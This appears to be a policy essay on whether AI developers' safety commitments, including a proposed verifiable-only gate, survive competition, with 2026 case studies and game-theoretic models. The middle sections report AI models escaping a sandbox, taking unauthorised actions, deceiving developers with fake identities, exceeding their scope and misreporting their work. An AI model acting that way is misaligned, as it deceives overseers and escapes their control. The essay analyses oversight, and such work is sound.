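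A policy with no exceptions could sometimes do harm. If a company discovers that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its current model, it may well be right to release a replacement it has ready, even if the replacement's safety depends partly on an argument that nobody has had time to check.

The danger comes two months later, when the team assessing the next model may treat the replacement as a safe baseline because it is in use and nothing has gone wrong. The unchecked argument would then be part of the evidence for a second model, although nobody granted an exception for that one. If a company adds one such argument in each of six model generations, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is about 53%.

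Competition also makes urgent cases more common, because a rival's release can make almost any delayed project look urgent. A manager who has approved one exception will find it harder to refuse the next team with a similar case. After a year of this, staff may plan their schedules assuming they will get an exception.

A reader of the company's reports might notice more results labelled "interim" or "pending further review", and promised follow-ups that never appear. The number of exceptions still open is more informative than the number granted, because a company that grants ten and checks each within a month is more careful than one that grants two and never checks them.

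### A threshold read generously

Deployment gates and other safety rules often apply only once a model reaches a threshold, so a developer can avoid a rule by deciding that its model falls just short of the threshold. In 2026 METR and Anthropic reached different judgements about one such threshold. According to Cotra's summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's threshold for AI-driven research has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work, and automated research must plausibly be the cause.

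METR had already criticised this part of the February edition of Anthropic's risk report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) also considered Anthropic's survey of its own staff weak evidence.

In the public version of the August edition, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor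 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The two sides could agree on all the numbers and still disagree about the threshold. If the estimate is 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true factor is above two is about 46%. If Anthropic was right that the estimate was probably too high, and the best figure was 1.8, the chance is about 25%. "Not yet" is a fair description of the best guess in both cases. But an early warning is meant to prompt action before anyone is sure, and a 25% chance of having crossed the threshold seems enough for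 that. Anthropic could reply that it had set the threshold at two, and that acting on every plausible crossing would in effect lower it to perhaps 1.7. That is a reasonable objection to acting as if the models had crossed the threshold, but it doesn't apply to telling the public how close they were.

This was a mild case, since Anthropic recorded its doubts and showed them to an outside reviewer. It also probably gained little from its reading of the threshold, since GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment there as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's own safety roadmap. By November, Anthropic was saying in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had.

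Without METR's access, outsiders would have seen only the words "not yet". Even with that access, they had to wait until sixteen weeks after the date of the models to learn how close the judgement had been. If a new generation arrived every two months, that would be enough time for nearly two. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details.

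Under a verifiable-only policy, a developer might, for example, accept a form of review only if it misses fewer than 5% of serious errors. If reviewers miss 12 of 250 planted errors, the measured rate is 4.8% and the review qualifies. A team that wants to go ahead will report that figure, even though the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

### Whether erosion is likelier than open repeal

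To repeal a policy, someone has to make the decision and defend it, and employees who joined because of the policy may leave. A policy can weaken without anyone deciding that it should, even through neglect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, although the company had officially adopted the safeguard throughout that period. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic's August risk report. The case concerns misuse, not alignment research, but it shows that a company can announce a safeguard and go without part of it for eleven months.

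There are also good reasons to doubt that erosion is the more likely outcome. Openly revising the policy may hurt a company less than it seems, because the company can present the new rule as an improvement, and developers have publicly revised their safety frameworks several times. Erosion also requires many people to go along with it for months, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist, whereas a few executives can repeal a policy in an afternoon. And a fast takeoff may leave too little time for standards to slip gradually. If a single conceptual question is holding up a very valuable model and no benchmark result comes close to settling it, the executives will have to wait or openly overrule the policy.

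Some of the evidence also points towards more caution. Chen and colleagues narrowed their claims between versions. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A company that read every boundary in its own favour would not have done that. But these acts were public, and the most important erosion would happen in private, so nobody can simply count cases of each kind and compare them.

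In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that Anthropic will apply its thresholds according to how dangerous a model looks. He expects it to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold whatever the wording, and to modify or ignore a threshold that a model has technically crossed if the model seems harmless. He thinks developers should honour thresholds as written. His prediction is worrying for a policy of accepting only verifiable results, because an unverified result that looks right can make a risky model seem harmless.

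The wording of the rule probably also matters. A developer that promises not to train above a stated amount of computing power can't reinterpret the number much, so it will have to break the promise or change it. A verifiable-only policy depends on what counts as reliable review and on whether a test represents the property it measures, and insiders can answer both questions more generously each month. Such a policy therefore seems more likely to erode before anyone openly revises it, though the evidence is thin. Open revision could follow once the written rule no longer describes what people do. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded the definition of its AI research threshold and described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance of the policy. That may be right, but a developer whose practice had already loosened could describe its own revision in the same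 words.

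## How AI developers' safety commitments have held up under competition

No major AI developer appears to have adopted a policy of refusing AI-produced alignment results that can't be verified, so there is no record of how one holds up under competition. Perhaps the nearest proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass it. A developer might therefore be able to pass with a convincing argument that nobody could check.

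The commitments AI developers have made cover resources for safety research, safeguards for models that reach a certain level of capability, and waits of a fixed length. A company could keep all of these promises and still accept safety arguments that nobody can check. The commitments are still useful evidence of whether developers keep a burdensome promise while their rivals press on.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

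In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised this work 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never provided the promised share and repeatedly turned down requests for chips.

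The promise was also vague, since it set no schedule. If the team was due 5% of the 2023 stock of computing power each year, and the company's total stock doubled every year, the team's allocation would be about 0.6% of the total by the fourth year. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given safety research a tiny share of its computing power.

A policy of accepting only verifiable results could fail in the same way as OpenAI's pledge, even though the pledge was about how much research the company would do, not which results it would accept. The team that needed the chips had to ask a company that also wanted them for products, and the public did not learn of the refusals until the team had broken up.

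### Clauses about rivals

Three leading developers have written frameworks that let them do less if their rivals do less. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework that April, it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

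Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the policy, if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because it would be adding little to the risk. Anthropic would then admit how high the overall risk is and press the US government to act. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic had foreseen a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency".

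As in the earlier two-developer game, one company adds little risk by relaxing its safeguards after a rival has, but several companies doing so can add much more. Suppose one careless release creates a 10% chance of disaster, and four other companies each calculate that dropping their own safeguards would add only two percentage points. If all four drop them, they add eight points, nearly as much as the release they were reacting to. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it would relax its safeguards, but its standard would still be set relative to the least careful company's.

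If a verifiable-only policy had a clause letting the developer set it aside once a rival accepted an unchecked argument, whether the policy held would depend on the clause's wording. Companies can rarely see what evidence a rival relied on, so a developer could easily persuade itself that the rival had accepted such an argument. If the developer had to confirm this first, as OpenAI's conditions require, it could seldom use the clause, and the policy would stay in force. Google DeepMind's wording does not require confirmation.

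### Revisions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections (AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3). According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the model had done better than earlier ones in internal tests of how well it could advise novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic applied the protections because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed its danger threshold, though it had not established that it did.

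Anthropic's commitment has come closer in practice than any other in the record to a verifiable-only policy, because the company acted when it lacked proof that the model was safe. But the commitment only required it to add safeguards, and it kept the commitment as it then stood by adding them and releasing the model. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had made the safeguards easier to provide by narrowing its security standard, which no longer required protection against certain insiders who already had access to systems handling the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

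A much larger change came in February 2026. Under its old policy, as GovAI summarises it, Anthropic had set capability levels, specified the safeguards each would require, and committed to pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap and added an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument for the change, which was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

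Critics and supporters of the company disagreed about how much had changed. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that the old policy had clearly presented itself as unconditional, which made the move to a conditional one "massive". The commenter is right about the size of the change, although the clause about lowering safeguards shows that the old promise was never quite unconditional. The old policy required Anthropic to pause unless a rival's recklessness justified continuing. Under the new one, Anthropic can continue unless its own leaders make two judgements that nobody outside can check, and a company in second place would never have to delay.

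Anthropic broke no rule in making the change. Its chief executive and responsible scaling officer could propose revisions, and its board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. Some later revisions strengthened outside scrutiny. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log, the Trust gained the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which still has the appendix about competitors, took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. A board that revises its policy this often could easily drop a policy of accepting only verifiable alignment results between one model and the next.

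Anthropic paused several times later that year, after removing its earlier promise to do so. Its behaviour, at least in public, became more cautious even though its written policy had weakened.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026 after their models took unauthorised actions. OpenAI did so after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

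OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that it had. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and launched GPT-6 Astra in September. The framework worked as written, but it required only protections that OpenAI could supply within weeks.

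Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some AI training for several weeks after two incidents, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before it could go back.

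Those exit criteria resemble a deployment gate, because the engineers returned to their old jobs when they had met a condition rather than on a set date. But the criteria were for security work, where a team can often test whether it has finished. A team that had to show that the next model was not scheming might never have met its condition.

The pauses may have been a smaller sacrifice than they seem. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in early September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra had left it short of computing power. A company with that shortage can pause a training run and use the chips to serve customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also telling staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival companies, which suggests that he did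 not want OpenAI to hold back alone for long.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

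Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds a likely explanation. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The dangerous behaviour was therefore closely related to the model's persistence, which would have been a selling point.

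The scrapping of Astra 6.1 is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a valuable product because of an alignment test. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He doubts that the company was trying to impress investors, who had recently reacted badly to talk of unsafe models.

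But the sacrifice was limited. GPT-6 Astra had come out the same month, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched two other GPT-6 models the week before. OpenAI could keep selling all three, and it said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it did not lose its work on the base. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers got the upgrade planned for October at most about two months late, in another form. OpenAI also had political reasons to look careful, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation.

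The comparison with an earlier model is also a weak standard, because a new model could do better than GPT-6 Astra on every test and still be badly misaligned. Jackson reports that, on the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

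Even excellent scores would not have been enough to release GPT-6.1 Astra under a verifiable-only policy with a deployment gate. OpenAI's decision is not direct evidence of whether it would have held back a model that passed its tests. Jackson's main objection is that OpenAI made the decision alone. He points out that it had repeatedly failed to contain its own models and had taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He adds that even if OpenAI keeps choosing well, trailing companies such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have enormous incentives to release whatever they have.

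### Anthropic's restraint in November 2026

Anthropic announced several restrictions in an essay by Dario Amodei on November 30. One was to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, no incident prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

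Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. Amodei said the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had separately limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

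Finally, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei called the wait experimental and a small first step. The wait gives reviewers some time and restricts the use of the model that would most speed up the race, but it ends after 14 days whether or not anyone has learned that the model is safe.

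It is easier to see how many staff Anthropic diverted than how much progress it lost. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks before, rose 15.9% that day. The rise may have had other causes, but it is hard to argue that investors punished the company for holding back.

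Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. But Anthropic delayed only one stage of the work, and its researchers could continue to improve algorithms and train smaller models. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn. If so, Anthropic gave up very little of its lead.

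Another commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be moving its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That seems right for an outright lie, but it is less reassuring if the delay was real and happened to suit Anthropic's schedule.

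Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was scathing about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from a model it can no longer stop, and that all progress halts during each wait. The waits would then delay that model by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks even this is generous, and he rejects the comparison with going full speed ahead, because Anthropic could stop development instead. He also objects that Amodei favours a wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt it without guarantees about competitors. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do.

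Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. One of StanislavKrym's commenters argued that a company should not stop alone if it thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. The argument is valid if the numbers are right. But a company's estimate of how much safer it is than its rivals is flattering and can't be checked, so a policy of relying only on verifiable results would rule out relying on it.

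Some critics had given up on Anthropic before the essay appeared. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Mowshowitz's judgement is more mixed. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decisions forced by circumstances in ways that are not obvious.

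### Comparing the cases

| Case | What prompted it | How the public learned | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge, 2023 | A voluntary promise | OpenAI announced it; former staff and journalists revealed the shortfall | OpenAI reportedly never paid in full |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, 2025 | Inability to rule out a danger | Anthropic's announcement | Extra safeguards, but no halt |
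| Anthropic's pledge to pause, dropped in 2026 | Rivals going ahead | Anthropic published the new policy | None, since Anthropic dropped it |
| Training pauses, summer 2026 | Incidents; for OpenAI, also a capability threshold | The companies' own statements | Weeks of training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | A newspaper report, confirmed the same day | One release, with a successor in November |
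| Anthropic's release pause, 2026 | Misuse filters below standard | Amodei's essay | Some delayed launches |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | The company's decision to raise its standard | Amodei's essay | At least six weeks of pretraining |

Most of the restraint developers showed in 2026 came after something had visibly gone wrong, when a model escaped, a test score fell, or a filter missed too much. After such a failure, people arguing for delay can point to specific evidence, which makes it embarrassing to overrule them. Engineers can also see what to repair and estimate roughly when they will finish. A question that nobody can answer gives neither group this help.

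The pretraining delay is the main exception. Without a failed test or incident, Anthropic decided that its existing work was not good enough to proceed. A verifiable-only policy would require the same attitude. But Anthropic set the standard and will decide in January whether it has met it, and the standard mostly concerns security and alignment work that the company expects to improve within weeks. The ASL-3 case is similar, because Anthropic accepted that it could not prove the model safe but already had safeguards it could apply.

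In every case the developer's own leadership could have waived the commitment, and making it public did not always prevent this. Anthropic openly replaced its best-known promise and cited rivals' behaviour as the reason. OpenAI's compute pledge was also public, but outsiders could not check whether the company was keeping it. Publicity probably works better for a decision like shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because anyone would notice if the model went on sale.

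The companies also gave up little relative to their leads. The longest known delays lasted weeks, and both leading developers slowed down in the same few months, so neither fell far behind the other. Nobody knows what either would have done if the delay had lasted a year, or if a rival had released a much better model halfway through.

There are too few cases to estimate how often developers keep their commitments. The record includes five acts of restraint in 2026, counting the two summer pauses separately, but a developer that gave way one time in five would still have about a one in three chance of holding firm five times in a row. The five cases were not independent, since they involved two companies in one half-year of alarming incidents and political pressure. Lapses are also less likely than restraint to become public, so the record probably makes the companies look more reliable than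 they are.

None of the cases shows a developer refusing a persuasive AI-written safety argument because nobody could check it. If a company has done this, outsiders probably saw what looked like an ordinary delay. Anthropic's decision in January could be more informative than the delay itself if the company publishes both its standard and its evidence, because outsiders could then see whether it began pretraining with an important question still open.

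## Commitments and conditions that could make the policy hold

A verifiable-only policy gives a developer a way to evaluate risk, but the developer must also be able to hold back when the evaluation finds too much of it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats these as separate abilities and calls the second capability restraint. Race pressure weakens that ability most directly. So far, the leaders who made a safety commitment have always been able to waive it. A company could make its own commitments harder to waive, and rivals or governments could make them harder still.

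### Conditions inside one company

A company could start by writing down, before training begins, the safety questions its next model raises and the check that will settle each one. This protects against gradually loosening standards, because nobody can decide after seeing the results which test mattered. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten plausible tests, independently. It gets through 30% of the time if the company named its test beforehand, but 97% of the time if the company can run all ten and then choose one the model passed.

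The list should be easy to lengthen and hard to shorten, since new models raise questions that nobody foresaw. It should also cover the overall safety assessment. In the earlier example of ten papers that share a theory, the final risk depended almost entirely on the chance that the theory was false. People could write down their estimate of that chance before they read the papers, when they have less reason to want it to be low.

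A list of questions is no use if the company can deploy with one still open, so the policy also needs a default of not deploying. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that such a rule would hold, because nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval.

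Westover describes gates that open when auditors find a company's argument convincing. A verifiable-only policy is stricter, because convincing an auditor isn't enough. But if no compelling case is possible yet, a strict gate would stay shut for every dangerous model, perhaps for years. Developers would then be under pressure to make exceptions or to change the list of questions or the policy itself.

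A gate can also discourage testing because, as Westover points out, a developer that must stop when its model misbehaves has less reason to run tests in which it might misbehave. Fixing the list of tests in advance helps, since skipping a listed test leaves it unresolved whether the model misbehaves.

Urgent cases, such as replacing a model that criminals are exploiting, still need exceptions, but people outside the product line should grant them and publish their decisions. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a narrow exception for emergencies, in which an outside auditor could authorise early use of one named checkpoint (a saved version of a model) to respond to one incident. A standards or legislative body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

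Unlike these rules, a lead over its rivals gives a company more time, but the company can use that time only once. If it is three months ahead and each model generation raises a question that delays it by six weeks, the lead is gone after two generations. The company also may not know how large its lead is, because rivals don't announce what they are using internally. A lead is therefore most useful when a question is nearly answered, and least useful for a conceptual question that could take anywhere from six months to several years.

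### A model clause

A company could put most of this into a short clause:

1. Before training a frontier model, the developer shall file with an outside auditor the safety questions that the model raises and the check that will answer each one. The developer may add questions later but may not remove any.
2. The developer may use the model for a purpose other than safety testing only when every question that bears on that purpose has an answer that has passed its check.
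3. An AI's approval shall not count as a check unless people have measured how often that AI misses planted errors in work of the same kind.
4. A panel with no responsibility for products, and with a majority from outside the company, may waive a question for one named use for up to 30 days. It shall publish the waiver within a week.
5. For each model, the auditor shall publish which questions remain open and whether the developer has complied.

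A company could try to evade this clause by denying that it had trained a new model and updating the old one under the same name, in steps that each seemed too small to need a list. annawang's proposal for a compulsory wait deals with this fairly well. The developer would file a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, so the auditor could tell which version was in use. The rule would apply to a whole family of models once one checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last to complete its wait. Someone would still have to decide what "substantially" means, and that could be disputed, just as METR and Anthropic could not agree on whether research had sped up by a factor of two.

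The company could also describe ordinary research as safety testing. For example, it might test whether a model can speed up the training of its successor by asking the model to try, and then keep the faster training code. The clause could forbid staff to reuse anything the model produces during testing. That would work for code but not for ideas, because researchers can't forget the good ones they have seen.

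Another gap in the clause is that it restricts what a developer does with a model but not further training. annawang would also leave training unrestricted, since blocking it would give developers a reason to test fewer checkpoints. But a model in reinforcement learning improves by attempting tasks and learning from the results, so a company could keep making it more capable for months while an important question about it stayed open. The clause would need a second gate during training, perhaps each time the computing power used to train the model doubles.

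The waiver clause is easier to fix. As drafted, it lets the panel renew a waiver every month. It should prohibit renewals and state that using a model under a waiver is not evidence that its successor is safe.

The company's best evasion would be to fill the list with questions it knows how to answer. It could ask whether the model passes ten known tests for deception instead of whether the model is scheming. It would then comply fully by running the tests carefully and reporting the results truthfully. To prevent this, the auditor would need the power to add questions. That brings back some of Westover's worries, including that auditors might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

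The board could also repeal the clause. Requiring six months' notice of any change would help, because at one model generation every two months, the old rule would still cover the next three models. But a board that can repeal the clause can probably repeal the notice period too. Preventing the two remaining evasions, an easy list and open repeal, requires somebody outside the company with the power to block them.

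### Matching commitments

Rivals could have some of that power. Under a matching commitment, a developer promises to keep a restriction as long as named rivals observably keep it too. In the earlier two-developer game, with a rival's safe win worth 0.5, each developer got 0.71 if both kept the policy, while one that broke it alone got 0.77. Suppose the rival sees the breach at once and responds by breaking its own policy. The first developer then gets only

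0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60

so it does better by keeping the policy. The threat is believable, because a rival that kept its policy alone would get 0.46.

Matching also works when an AI's persuasive argument makes the 20% risk look like 8%. Breaking the policy then appears to give 0.92 × 0.75 = 0.69, still less than the 0.71 from keeping it. With immediate matching, each developer wins half the time whatever it does, so breaking the policy brings no competitive advantage. Breaking it looks attractive only to a developer that believes unchecked results are at least as safe as checked ones.

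Immediate detection is a lot to ask for. Let q be the chance that the rival sees the breach and matches it in time to cancel the advantage. A developer that knows the true risk keeps its policy if

0.60q + 0.77(1 − q) < 0.71

which means that q has to be above about a third. If the risk looks like 8%, breaking alone appears to be worth 0.88 and a matched breach 0.69, so q has to be above about 88%. Monitoring that would deter a clear-headed developer may be much too weak to deter one that a convincing argument has misled.

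Matching commitments can also collapse by accident. Suppose there are six model generations a year, each with a 5% chance that one developer wrongly concludes the other has cheated. If any false alarm ends the agreement, the agreement has a 26% chance of ending within a year. Developers should therefore confirm a breach before responding, and should then suspend their own policies for a stated period instead of dropping them. However, responding more slowly gives a developer that really is cheating more time to do so.

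A promise to stop later is also hard to believe. Westover argues that a company shows it is serious by giving something up now, and that countries and companies would struggle to coordinate at the last minute. On this view, Anthropic's 14-day wait is useful partly as a rehearsal. Lifland makes a similar point about practising the technique.

### What evaluators would have to see

Rivals can match a breach only if they learn of it. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the arrangement regardless of what other companies did. By November,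 Amodei wrote, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show some of what access can and can't achieve. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, and that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

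This is unsatisfactory for a reader who wants to check METR's reasoning, but a matching commitment requires much less information. A rival only has to learn whether the company kept its policy, and an evaluator could report that without revealing how either company trains its models. Using the same evaluators at both companies would help, because each company would then have the same reasons to trust them.

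Evaluators may never learn which arguments persuaded people to approve a model, but they can more easily find out whether it is doing research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips, including who ran it and which model it used. Each company would sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their example, capabilities research takes 64% of the computing power and serving customers takes 19%. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely, but an auditor with the full logs could check whether a model with unresolved safety questions had been helping to build its successor.

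A matching commitment should apply to the deployment gate rather than to the state of mind of the people in charge, because rivals can observe the gate through evaluators and logs. Each company would promise not to let any model do research on its successor until every listed question has passed its check. The evaluators would read the list, the logs and the record of checks.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the comparison with banks because bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them, and evaluators invited in by a company have nothing similar. In the two-developer game, the rival's response serves as the penalty, but a poor one, since responding raises the risk for everybody. It also fails when both companies make the same mistake. If the same persuasive argument convinced both to open their gates, the evaluators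 could report two breaches, but neither company would want to punish the other.

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Doing so would partly answer Karpf.

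### A third developer outside the agreement

Now suppose there is a third developer that has joined no agreement and accepts any result that looks right. If it wins, the chance of disaster is 20%. Call its chance of winning p while the other two keep their policies. If they both break them, they go faster and its chance falls to 5%. With any rival's safe win still worth 0.5, each of the two gets

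both keep: (1 − p) × 0.71 + p × 0.8 × 0.5

both break: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59

They do better by keeping the agreement as long as p is below about 39%. The limit is much lower if they come to believe their own unchecked results carry only an 8% risk, or if they see no value in the outsider's success, as American companies might if the outsider were in an authoritarian state.

| Value of the outsider's safe win | Highest p if the risk is seen as 20% | Highest p if it looks like 8% |
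|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 12% |
| 0 | 20% | 8% |

An outsider with a one in eight chance of winning could therefore break up an agreement between two much stronger companies. Matching can't restrain the outsider, because it gets nothing in return for holding back.

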